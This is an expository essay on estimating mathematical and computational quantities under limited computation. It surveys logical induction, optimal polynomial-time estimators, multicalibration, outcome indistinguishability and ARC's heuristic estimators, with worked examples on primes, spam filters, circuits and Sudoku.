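In some sequences the overall frequency of true sentences never settles. The paper gives an example with blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a block are true if one hard-to-compute digit of pi is even, and false otherwise. If the digits can't be predicted, the right probability for each sentence is 50%. Yet by the end of the fourth block, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences have the same answer, so either at least 90% or at most 10% of the sentences rated at 50% are true. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by limiting how much weight a rule can give to sentences while earlier answers are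 still unknown, and the price of each new sentence still tends to 50 cents.

No sentence about a digit stays priced at 10 cents forever. Once the prover has settled the digit, a trader can make a certain profit every day by buying the sentence if it is true or selling it if it is false, until its price approaches $1 or zero. This is Reichenbach's rule with "known" taken to mean "proved so far". The price reflects the frequencies in classes that quick programs can recognise until the frequency in the singleton class has been worked out, which then overrides the others.

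A logical inductor can also give a true statement a high probability before the prover has proved it. Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once, and the prover can check each input only by running the program. For large enough n, the inductor on day n gives "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" a probability close to 1, even if the run won't finish for years. It also gives the three possible outputs probabilities that sum to about 1, without needing to know which is correct.

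### The best estimate in polynomial time

Someone who mainly wants accuracy could ask for the estimate with the lowest squared error that a fast program can achieve. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) introduces this idea with a bet on whether a passing car's licence plate number, 7614829, is prime. About 6% of numbers that size are prime. This one is odd and isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 22%.

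Each division narrows the reference class and takes little time. If the person making the bet kept dividing by 7, 11 and the other primes in order, the probability that 7614829 is prime would rise above 60%, then drop to zero at the 58th prime, because the number is 271 × 28,099. Each estimate uses the information available at that point, but the estimates get further from the truth until the division by 271.

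Kosoy considers yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a distribution, with a number k that sets their size. An estimator is a program that runs in time polynomial in k and returns a number for each question. Let A be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is optimal if, for every other estimator Q that runs in polynomial time,

average of (P − A)² ≤ average of (Q − A)² + ε(k),

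where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in k.

An optimal estimator can't be consistently too high or too low on a large class that a fast program could recognise. Suppose such a class contains 5% of the questions, and P is too low by 0.2 on all of them. A fast program that recognised the class and added 0.2 to P's estimates there would reduce the average squared error by 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. This is why, under some further conditions, optimal estimators are calibrated. Among the questions to which P gives a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, the share whose answer is yes approaches that range as k grows, if such questions are common enough. Multicalibration is a related requirement that covers many classes at once.

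Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, they can be used to construct questions with definite answers for which no polynomial-time estimator does noticeably better than always giving a probability of 1/2. A slower program could find every answer.

Finding an optimal estimator for a particular problem is usually hard, because it requires proving that no fast program does better. Kosoy proves two general existence theorems using a looser standard for which errors are small enough to ignore. In one, the estimator is given a short string that can depend on the size of the question but not otherwise on the question asked. Every problem then has an optimal estimator, almost trivially, because the string can contain the best short program.

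The other theorem requires a way to generate example questions, each with an estimate of its answer, where the estimates are right on average. The estimator runs every program up to a certain length on these examples and uses the one with the lowest total squared error. For programs of up to 10 bits, running about 2,000 programs on 10,000 examples takes about 20 million runs. For a neural network, the examples would come from forward passes on random inputs. This only makes sense if the person has time for many passes in advance but less time when the real question arrives.

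Unlike a logical inductor, Kosoy's optimal estimators aren't meant to give probabilities to every mathematical sentence. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime will be settled in a predictable time, but a bet on whether odd perfect numbers exist may never be. A question about a network's output is like the primality question, because one forward pass settles it. An optimal estimator is accurate only on average over the distribution, so it can still be badly wrong about a particular input.

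### Distant guarantees and chosen time limits

All of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Every price could be zero for the first billion days and the criterion would still hold, so we can't use it to judge whether today's prices are sensible. The constant c in the definition of an irreducible pattern creates a similar problem. If c · K(W) is 100, the bound allows any frequency until W has picked out about 23,000 sentences.

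There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin below $1, and give a deadline after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price after each deadline. If a proof exists, the search finds it. Otherwise the price settles below $1, and we eventually see it outside a margin after the deadline for that margin. But no program can decide provability in a theory that is able to describe programs, so no program can give these deadlines. The argument depends on sentences that may have no proof, so it doesn't rule out deadlines for questions that a computation of known length will settle, such as a network's output, although the criterion itself doesn't set any.

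The paper calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compares it with Ray Solomonoff's ideal method for predicting observations. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but it resembles practical methods that combine the advice of many experts.

Someone also has to choose the time limit, and the theories give no method for doing so. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short statement of logical induction, notes that polynomial time isn't essential to the definition. With a stricter limit on traders, the market's prices would reflect fewer patterns but need less computation. The choice of limit can change the answer. For a digit of pi, a short limit gives a probability of 0.1 and a long enough one gives 0 or 1. Savage's complaint about the cost of thinking therefore still stands, because a theorem about all polynomial-time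 programs doesn't help someone decide whether one more forward pass is worth 9p. Users also can't direct a logical inductor towards a question they care about, because it has no method for choosing what to work on next.

The philosopher David Corfield raised this last problem in the discussion under Yuan's article. He thought one of the most interesting aspects of the subject was what gives mathematicians good reason to believe a conjecture, and he emphasised their ability to see analogies between fields. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, replied that the market can detect some analogies. If a program can quickly write down two sequences of hard sentences, and the corresponding sentences are usually both true or both false, their prices will converge, except for differences that improve the predictions. And if mathematicians' creative leaps follow some polynomial-time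 procedure, a trader could follow it too.

That is a good answer about accuracy, but it doesn't recover the mathematicians' reasons. Suppose a program returns 1 if an odd number of its input bits are ones. One trader might have noticed that flipping the last bit always changes the answer, while another might have a long record in which half the outputs were 1. Both would push the price of a 1 on an unseen input towards 50 cents, and nobody could tell from the price which trader was responsible. Either trader would gain influence through its record of profits.

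A record is least useful for the valve that opens wrongly on one input in 10²⁰, because the market, like someone sampling inputs, would almost certainly have no failures to learn from after a billion runs. A trader that found the fault by studying the weights could profit from it, but the criterion doesn't guarantee that this would affect prices by any particular day. Deductive estimation tries to avoid the wait by working from the network's structure, which contains the fault even before anyone has observed a failure.

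## Multicalibration and the use of many affordable classes at once

A logical inductor's prices become sensible only in the long run, and nobody can calculate in general how long that takes. Computer scientists who study fairness have proposed a standard that a predictor can meet with a known amount of data and computation, and that removes the need to choose a single reference class. Alfred, at the rodeo, was both a Boy Scout and a Canadian, and Reichenbach's rule gave no way to choose between the two groups' figures. Under the new standard, a single set of predictions for everybody at the rodeo must have the right average among the scouts and among the Canadians.

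*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. If people in one community seldom do, the bank could give everyone there the same low probability. That would be right on average but would shut out the members who are likely to repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore want the predictions to be right in every sizeable group that a simple computation can pick out. This protects the reliable borrowers as long as the bank's records can identify them.

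### Calibration within a class

Let p*ᵢ be the true probability of the outcome for individual i, and let xᵢ be the prediction. If the individuals are messages and the outcome is that a spam filter flags them, every p*ᵢ is 0 or 1. A predictor is accurate in expectation on a class S, within a tolerance α, if

|average over S of (xᵢ − p*ᵢ)| ≤ α.

A predictor that meets this condition on every class in a collection C is multiaccurate. The condition is fairly weak. If every member of S has a probability of 1/2, a predictor can assign 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half and still be accurate in expectation.

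Calibration rules this out by sorting the members of S by their predictions. Let Sᵥ be the members whose prediction is v. The predictor is α-calibrated on S if, for every v,

|v − average over Sᵥ of p*ᵢ| ≤ α,

where the check may leave out up to a share α of S. A predictor is multicalibrated on C if it is α-calibrated on every class in C. The collection might contain every class defined by four of a message's bits, or every class that a small decision tree can recognise. The classes may overlap, but each must contain at least a share γ of the population.

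A program also has to be able to recognise the members of a class in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 0.2 in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the forecast was unfair to her city's sunny days, which were just as sunny as the other city's. But nobody could have picked out those days beforehand. The class of sunny days is defined by the outcome, like the selection "take the heads", which von Mises did not allow.

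### Patching two overlapping groups

A simple algorithm produces a multiaccurate predictor:

1. Give every individual a prediction of 1/2.
2. For each class in C, use examples with known outcomes to estimate the average outcome, and subtract the average prediction.
3. If the difference is larger than the tolerance, add it to every prediction in the class, cutting off the results at 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no class needs a change.

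Suppose one of a spam filter's 100 input bits records whether a message contains a link, and another records whether its sender is unknown. Half of all possible messages contain a link, half have an unknown sender, and a quarter have both. The filter flags 30% of the messages with both and 10% of the others, so it flags 20% of messages with links and 20% of those from unknown senders. Let C contain just these two classes, and let the tolerance be 0.01. With exact averages, the predictions change as follows.

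| Patch | Link only | Both | Unknown sender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Links, −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unknown senders, −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Links, +0.075 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Unknown senders, −0.0375 | 0.275 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Links, +0.01875 | 0.294 | 0.106 | 0.313 |
| True rate | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Patching one class disturbs the other because they share messages, but the error halves with each patch. The final predictions are accurate on average to within 0.01 for both classes, but they are almost exactly reversed, at about 0.3 for messages with one feature and 0.1 for messages with both.

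The multicalibration algorithm checks each predicted value separately. (In practice it groups predictions into narrow intervals and skips very small groups.) After the first patch, messages from unknown senders have two different predictions. Those at 0.2 contain links, and the filter flags 30% of them, so the algorithm adds 0.1. Those at 0.5 don't contain links, and the algorithm subtracts 0.4. The messages with links that are still at 0.2 have known senders, and the algorithm subtracts 0.1. All three predictions now match the true rates.

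That result was partly luck. If every prediction had started at 0.2, the predictor would already have been calibrated on both classes, and the algorithm would have stopped immediately with three wrong predictions. The prediction for the overlap is guaranteed to be right only if C includes the overlap as a class. Messages with neither feature stay at 0.5 because no class in C contains them.

The first algorithm has to stop because every patch brings the predictions closer to the truth. If the average error on S is δ and S has |S| members, adding δ to their predictions reduces the total squared distance from the true probabilities by

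2δ · δ|S| − δ²|S| = δ²|S|.

Cutting off predictions at 0 and 1 can only reduce the distance further. In a population of N, every patch has |δ| > α and |S| ≥ γN, so each patch reduces the distance by more than α²γN. The distance starts at N/4 or less, since no probability is more than 1/2 away from 1/2, so there can be at most 1/(4α²γ) patches. That limit is 5,000 in the example, where five were enough. With estimated averages, each patch reduces the distance slightly less, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the limit is still proportional to 1/(α²γ). For multicalibration they give a limit proportional to 1/(α⁴γ), because the groups being patched can be smaller.

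### The cost of data and of searching

The finished predictor is a list of patches, and it makes a prediction by checking in order which of them apply. The limit on the list's length depends on α and γ, but not on how many classes C contains or how complicated the filter is.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of |C|, the number of classes. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that log|C|/(α²γ) examples are enough for multiaccuracy, and log|C|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) for multicalibration. Suppose C contains every class defined by fixing four of the filter's 100 bits. There are about 63 million of these, and each contains 1/16 of the messages, so γ = 1/16. With α = 0.05, the first formula gives about 115,000 examples and the second about 16 billion. Each example requires one forward pass.

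Multicalibration needs more examples partly because each round of patches changes which groups the algorithm checks next. If it keeps using the same examples, it can end up fitting chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any single example can affect the results of the checks.

Searching for a violated class can take far more steps than the number of examples needed. Suppose each class contains the messages with an odd number of ones among some chosen subset of the 100 bits. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ such classes, and each contains half the messages. By the formula for multiaccuracy, about 55,000 examples would be enough. But checking the classes one by one would take about as many steps as a brute-force search through all possible messages.

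Some collections have enough structure for a faster search, which requires a method called a weak agnostic learner. Whenever some class in C matches a given set of labels noticeably better than chance, the learner finds a rule that also does, though perhaps less well. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use such a learner to find where the predictions are wrong. They also prove the converse, that any fast algorithm for multicalibration on C would provide a fast weak agnostic learner for C. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time must therefore grow in general as some power of |C|.

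### Two models that fit the same classes

In the spam example, two predictors are both calibrated on messages with links and on messages from unknown senders. One gives 0.3 to messages with both features and 0.1 to those with only one, while the other gives 0.2 to all of them. We now have to choose a predictor instead of a reference class. Roth and Tolbert call this the reference class problem at scale. It arises when two models have the right averages, within ε, on all the classes anyone has checked, but differ by more than ε on at least a fraction ε of cases. They argue that data can settle this problem, even though it can't determine the probability for a single person.

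The argument, which comes from earlier work by Roth and others, uses the cases where the two models disagree as reference classes. If the models differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of all cases, those cases can be split into two groups according to which model's prediction is higher. At least one group then contains a share ε/2 or more of all cases. The models' average predictions for that group are more than ε apart, so at least one of them is off from the true frequency by more than ε/2. Patching that model on the group lowers its average squared error by an amount proportional to ε³. Squared error can't go below zero, so the process ends within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³. By then the models' predictions are within ε of each other on all but a share ε of cases, and neither model is less accurate than before.

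In the spam example, the first model's prediction is higher than the second's only on messages with both features. A sample of these messages would show that the filter flags about 30% of them, so the second model's prediction is too low there, and the patch raises it to 0.3.

Roth and Tolbert also estimate how many rounds and examples it takes to reconcile two models whose average squared error is at most 0.1. Making them agree within 0.05 on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds and at most 34,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. These numbers don't depend on how detailed the records are.

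They contrast their approach with Salmon's homogeneous classes. A class is homogeneous if no relevant way of dividing it changes the frequency, and no finite amount of data or computation can check every division. For the filter, a homogeneous class would have to consist entirely of flagged messages or entirely of unflagged ones. Multicalibration uses only divisions that a program can carry out with little computation and that leave enough cases to estimate a frequency. By that standard, 0.3 can be an acceptable prediction for messages with both features, although a finer division would separate the flagged ones from the rest.

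Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for individuals. If an insurer wants to know Alice's risk of dying, she may be among the 5% of cases on which the models still disagree. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Two models that both gave 0.2 to every message with a link or an unknown sender would agree from the start, leaving no disagreement to use as a reference class. The argument does show that nobody with enough data has to choose between two very different models that fit the data equally well.

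### Why the singleton class drops out

Correcting an average error of ε on a class that contains a share μ of the cases lowers the average squared error by about ε²μ. For a single 100-bit message, μ is 1/2¹⁰⁰. If the predictor gives 0.1 to a message that the filter flags, correcting that prediction lowers the average squared error by 0.81/2¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻³¹. A random sample would almost certainly not include the message. C could include singleton classes only if γ were as low as 1/2¹⁰⁰, and the limit on the number of patches would then exceed the number of possible messages.

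This answers the argument for always running the program, and no class has to be banned. Someone who has run the filter on one message can change the prediction for that message from 0.1 to 1 with almost no effect on calibration. But multicalibration doesn't require anyone to run the filter.

However, leaving out small classes doesn't always rule out exact computation. The filter flags 15% of all messages, so the class of flagged messages is large, and a program can recognise each member with one forward pass. If C includes every sizeable class that a program can recognise with that much computation, a multicalibrated predictor has to give nearly 1 to almost all the flagged messages and nearly 0 to almost all the others, so it has to do much the same computation as the filter. To allow estimates like 0.1, the limit on computation has to be less than one forward pass.

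Ignoring classes of low weight also means ignoring rare failures. For the valve that opens wrongly on one input in 10²⁰, a predictor that always gives zero is calibrated within any practical tolerance on every sizeable class. Even if all the failures fell into a class with 1/16 of the inputs, the failure rate there would be only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same idea as a test. A randomly drawn case is paired with either its real outcome or an outcome drawn using the predicted probability. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every test in a chosen set accepts the two kinds of pair equally often, within ε. In the paper's example, a medical board audits predictions of survival. The standard is closely related to multiaccuracy if the board sees only patients and outcomes, and to multicalibration if it also sees each patient's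 prediction. Stricter versions let the board query the predictor about other patients or read its code, and the predictor may then have to be far more complex than the tests it must pass. If half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell them apart, a prediction of 1/2 for everyone passes. Dwork and colleagues consider this the best prediction that limited computation allows.

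### Accuracy over a distribution of expressions

Multicalibration relies on examples with known outcomes, and each example requires a forward pass when the quantity is a single output of the filter. A mathematical expression can require too much computation to evaluate even once. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried to apply a similar standard to such expressions in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). They wanted a test for heuristic estimators, which are algorithms that take a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and return a best guess. Their guiding principle was that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

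To make this exact, they draw an expression Y from a distribution D. Let X be a predictor, meaning some number that a program can quickly compute from the expression. An estimator f is X-accurate if

average over D of (Y − f(Y)) · X = 0.

If X is 1 on a class of expressions and 0 elsewhere, the condition means that f has the right average on that class. In general, it means that adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce the average squared error. For example, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The estimator 3c₂ has the right average but is not c₁-accurate, because adding 2c₁ would improve it. With several predictors, ordinary linear regression finds a weighted sum of them that is accurate with respect to each.

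Christiano and colleagues first tried this on the expected product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero. A theorem gives the answer as a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term multiplies the covariances of the pairs. For four variables it is

Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃,

where Σᵢⱼ is the covariance of variables i and j. For 40 variables there are about 3 × 10²³ terms. But a program can quickly compute some partial sums. If it only pairs variables within ten groups of four, it covers 59,049 terms by multiplying ten short sums like the one above.

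Each partial sum is a reasonable estimate by itself, but combining two of them is harder. Suppose the covariances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If two partial sums have a terms each and share c of them, the regression weight on each sum is a/(a + c). This means adding sums that share no terms and roughly averaging sums that share nearly all of them.

Counting the shared terms is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. Christiano and colleagues prove this by designing pairs of partial sums whose number of shared terms equals the number of ways to make a logical formula true. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. So the best weighted sum of two estimates can be hard to compute even when each estimate is quick to compute.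 Patching wouldn't avoid the problem, because it needs the true values of sample expressions, which are also #P-hard to compute.

The proof covers only weighted sums. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other fast method can combine the estimates with exact accuracy either. A fast method can sometimes achieve approximate accuracy, since a program can draw random terms from one partial sum and check how many belong to the other. Their algorithm slows down when the partial sums are nearly redundant, and they leave open whether a fast method exists for every case.

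Christiano and colleagues' other test was the permanent of a square matrix. The permanent is the sum of the products of every set of entries that has one from each row and one from each column. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. They considered three quick estimates, based on the sums of the rows, the sums of the columns and the sum of the whole matrix. Regression over matrices of independent standard normal entries combines these estimates accurately. For 3 × 3 matrices, the weights are about 0.87, 0.87 and −0.30.

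The negative weight can make the combined estimate negative even when every entry of the matrix is positive, in which case the permanent, a sum of products of entries, must be positive. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with one entry of 1 and eight of 0.01 has a permanent of about 0.0002, but the combined estimate is about −0.0027. A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-matrix estimate. It is never negative for a matrix of positive entries, but it fails the accuracy conditions, which concern additive, not multiplicative, corrections.

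Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy over a distribution D was not an adequate standard for heuristic estimators, though they still thought an estimator's errors should be unpredictable to it. Besides objecting to the computation needed to combine estimates and to the negative permanents, they said the choice of D seems arbitrary. The same objection applies to estimating the share of all messages that the filter flags. D would have to be a distribution over filters, perhaps all filters of the same size or only those trained on similar messages, and choosing between these is another reference class problem. If D contained only the filter in question, an accurate estimate of the share would have to be exact.

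## Heuristic estimators and the arguments they are given

The accuracy tests of 2024 needed a distribution of expressions, which someone had to choose. The original definition of a heuristic estimator needs none, because it concerns a single quantity and whatever arguments people have found about it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, modelled the estimator on a proof verifier, a program that reads a mathematical statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof works. If it doesn't, the statement stays undecided. A heuristic estimator always returns a number, written

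G(Y | Π),

where Y is the quantity and Π is the set of heuristic arguments. If Π is empty, the number is a default. A verifier needs only one valid proof, but an estimator has to combine arguments. If Alice finds a reason for a higher number and Bob finds a reason for a lower one, the estimate should reflect both.

Nobody has yet built a general estimator of this kind. The definition describes what one should do.

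### The presumption of independence

If no argument in Π connects X and Y, the default estimate of their product is the product of their estimates. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this the presumption of independence.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if the two events are independent, the probability is about 1/(ln N)². Near 10,000 that is about one number in 85, so we expect about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100.

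Further arguments change this estimate. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. If x isn't divisible by 3, then x + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third of the time, which multiplies its chance of being prime by 3/4. Together with similar corrections for 5, 7, 11 and so on, these raise the original estimate by about 32%.

There are in fact four pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, which is more than expected, but even a good estimate can miss by chance. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this from a more serious error, overlooking a connection. For example, the same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 gives infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The estimate allowed for chance but not for this parity argument, which nobody had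 yet put into Π.

### Twenty digits

In an example from the 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. An estimator given no arguments treats all ten digits as equally likely in each place, so it estimates each of the twenty terms as 4.5 and Y as 90.

An argument can be a proof of one digit. The square of 10.049875 is less than 101 and the square of 10.049876 is more, so the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5. The estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A cruder argument might show only that √101 is between 10.049875 and 10.049879. The digit could then be 5, 6, 7 or 8, which average 6.5, so the estimate would be 92.

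Proving the digits in order changes the estimate as follows.

| Digits proved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the sum | 90 | 90.5 | 90 | 91 | 77 | 81 | 90 | 78 |

Exact computation is the last step in a series of refinements, and the estimator has a usable answer at every earlier step.

A heuristic estimator's estimate reflects only the arguments in Π, which limits how specific it is. Reichenbach's rule left it unclear whether "known" statistics included everything a reasoner could work out. For a heuristic estimator, even simple arithmetic counts as an argument. The estimator must return 2 for the constant 2, but it needn't return 4 for 2 × 2 until someone supplies the multiplication. Someone who wants the probability that a spam filter will flag a message can supply the record of a whole forward pass, but can also supply only a few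 facts about the filter's first layer.

The available computation then goes into finding arguments and reading them. Reading should be quick, since the definition requires an efficient program. Finding good arguments may be much harder, as Wu (2025) points out in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*. The definition doesn't specify how much computation to use on either, so it doesn't determine whether to stop after eight digits or continue to all twenty.

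It does restrict how estimates may change. Before anyone proves the first digit, the next estimate could be anything from 85.5 to 94.5, and the average of the ten possibilities is 90, the current estimate. If the average were 92, the estimator should already be returning 92. In general, for any smaller set of arguments Π′ inside Π, the 2024 paper requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

This is one exact form of the paper's principle of unpredictable errors. It's a weak test by itself, because a programmer could satisfy it with a special rule for expressions that contain G.

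More argument can make an estimate worse, as it did between the eighth digit and the sixteenth. Christiano and colleagues accept this and give a simpler case, in which A, B and C are each either +1 or −1 and the estimate of A + B + C starts at 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has doubled the error. But B and C have four equally likely combinations, and the average squared error over all four falls from 3 to 2. So an honest search for arguments helps on average, though not every time. Someone searching dishonestly, however, could prove the values of only those of the twenty digits that are 5 or more. Every proof would be valid, and the estimate would rise to 109.5.

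### Proofs as arguments

Christiano and colleagues want heuristic arguments to be at least as powerful as proofs. Their condition, respect for proofs, is that any proof of Y ≥ 0 can be turned into an argument π such that G(Y | Π) ≥ 0 for every Π that contains π. They also require linearity, meaning the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. Together with the rule for constants, these conditions keep the estimate within any proved bounds and make it exact when the bounds are equal. For example, if Y is provably at least 3 and at most 5, then Y − 3 and 5 − Y are both at least 0, so given the arguments from both proofs, the estimate of Y must be between 3 and 5.

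A forward pass is a proof of what the network returns on one input. Once Π includes that proof, the estimate for that output must equal the true value, whatever other arguments Π contains. The singleton class overrides the others only once someone has done the computation, as with a logical inductor's prices.

An estimator can respect proofs and still not be sensible. Suppose an estimator reads proved bounds and returns the midpoint between them. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated for anyone to prove anything more. The estimate of AB should be 1/4, but the estimator returns 1/2, the midpoint of 0 and 1. It also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so its estimates for the four products add up to 2, even though the products always add up to 1.

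### A circuit that uses one gate twice

Logic circuits are a more exact example of what an argument has to point out. A circuit combines input bits through gates such as AND, OR and XOR, where XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The task is to estimate how often the circuit returns 1 on random inputs.

Christiano and colleagues work through an example with three input bits. The following circuit, with input bits z₁, z₂ and z₃, has the same values as theirs.

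- g is z₁ XOR z₃.
- The first AND gate combines g with (z₁ OR z₂).
- The second AND gate combines g with (z₂ OR z₃).
- The output is the XOR of the two AND gates.

The simplest estimator treats the inputs to every gate as independent. Each OR is 1 with probability 3/4, and g is 1 with probability 1/2, so the estimator assigns each AND gate a probability of 3/8. It then assigns the XOR (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true value is 2/8, because the circuit returns 1 only on 100 and 001.

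The figure of 3/8 for each AND gate happens to be right. The mistake is in how often both are 1 at once. Independence gives 9/64 for this, but both gates use g, so they tend to be 1 together, and the true figure is 2/8. The probability of the XOR is

3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × (probability that both are 1),

which is 30/64 with the first figure and 2/8 with the second. So the argument the estimator needs is that the two AND gates are both 1 in a quarter of cases.

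Someone could also supply this in two parts. The first part is only that both gates use g. If the two ORs are still treated as independent, both AND gates are 1 with probability 1/2 × 9/16 = 9/32, and the estimate for the output falls to 3/16, which is too low but much closer than 30/64. The second part is that when g is 1, exactly one of z₁ and z₃ is 1, so one OR is 1 and the other equals z₂. Both AND gates are then 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2, and the estimate is exactly 2/8.

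Brute force would take only eight runs of this circuit. In a larger problem, missing a connection can cause a much larger error. Wu estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids, which are 9 × 9 grids where every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Treating all 27 requirements as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids. Filling the nine boxes correctly first, and then treating the rows and columns as independent, gives 15,218. The true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹.

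Much of this error comes from the rows. Once three side-by-side boxes and two of the rows through them are correct, the third row must be correct too, because only one copy of each digit is left for it. Wu's second estimate treats that third row as another unlikely event. Leaving out one of every three rows and one of every three columns raises the estimate to about 3 × 10¹⁹. If we also count exactly how often all three rows through correct boxes are correct, and assume independence only between the rows as a whole and the columns as a whole, we get 6.66 × 10²¹, within 0.3% of the true number.

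Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe an estimator for circuits that add and multiply real numbers. Each argument it is given is a list of pairs of gates. The estimator tracks the covariance of each pair on the list and sets all other covariances to zero. Its running time grows with the number of gates plus the length of the list. A circuit with 10,000 gates has about 50 million pairs, so listing only a few thousand important ones could save a lot of work.

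But the zeros can contradict a proof. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the list includes a covariance of 0.9 for X and Y and another of 0.9 for Y and Z. If the estimator sets the covariance of X and Z to zero, its estimate of (X − 2Y + Z)² is 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. In this case a better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. The same problem arises in cumulant propagation, an extended method that tracks relationships among larger groups of variables, and the researchers know of no fast way to fix it there.

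Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have, but they know of no estimator with all six. Four are the rule for constants, linearity, respect for proofs and the presumption of independence. The other two are that irrelevant arguments shouldn't change an estimate, and that repeating or reordering arguments shouldn't either. The presumption of independence and the rule about irrelevant arguments don't yet have exact statements, because nobody has defined when an argument gives a reason to think that two quantities are related.

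### Deduction and induction

This definition doesn't rule out sampling. An estimator could take as an argument a list of randomly drawn inputs and their outputs, and return the average output. Christiano, Neyman and Xu therefore distinguish deductive estimators from inductive ones. A program's definition determines facts about its structure, and those facts determine its outputs. A deductive estimator works in the same order, from the definition to the structure to an estimate of the average. An inductive estimator starts from some observed outputs and predicts that others will be similar, on the assumption that something in the program is producing them.

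The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation where much of this work took place, calls deductive estimates mechanistic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a program that reads n bits. A simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0 but reveals nothing else about its structure. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler estimates that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator returns

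100/2ⁿ,

because it has exact values for 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and no argument that connects them to the rest. If n is 100, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

If the program always returns 1, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. Christiano and colleagues agree that 1,000 ones from 1,000 random inputs would be more convincing than a heuristic argument. But ARC believes, though it has not proved, that a program that always returns 1 should have a short explanation for doing so. In its view, the estimator should return 1 once Π contains that explanation.

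A sampler can't show why the outputs are 1. It would give the same answer if someone had scrambled the code beyond understanding. Heuristic arguments can also help with the valve that opens wrongly on one input in 10²⁰, even if nobody has seen it open. Suppose an argument shows that the valve opens only if 66 conditions hold, each of which is true half the time, and no argument connects them. The estimate is 1/2⁶⁶, or about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰. If a second argument shows that two of the conditions almost always agree, the estimate doubles.

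A sampler uses the 100 observed inputs as a reference class for all the others, which is reasonable only if they are representative. A deductive estimator treats each output as one term in the total, so its answer changes by the same amount however someone picked the inputs. It therefore can't correct for a person who proves only the large digits.

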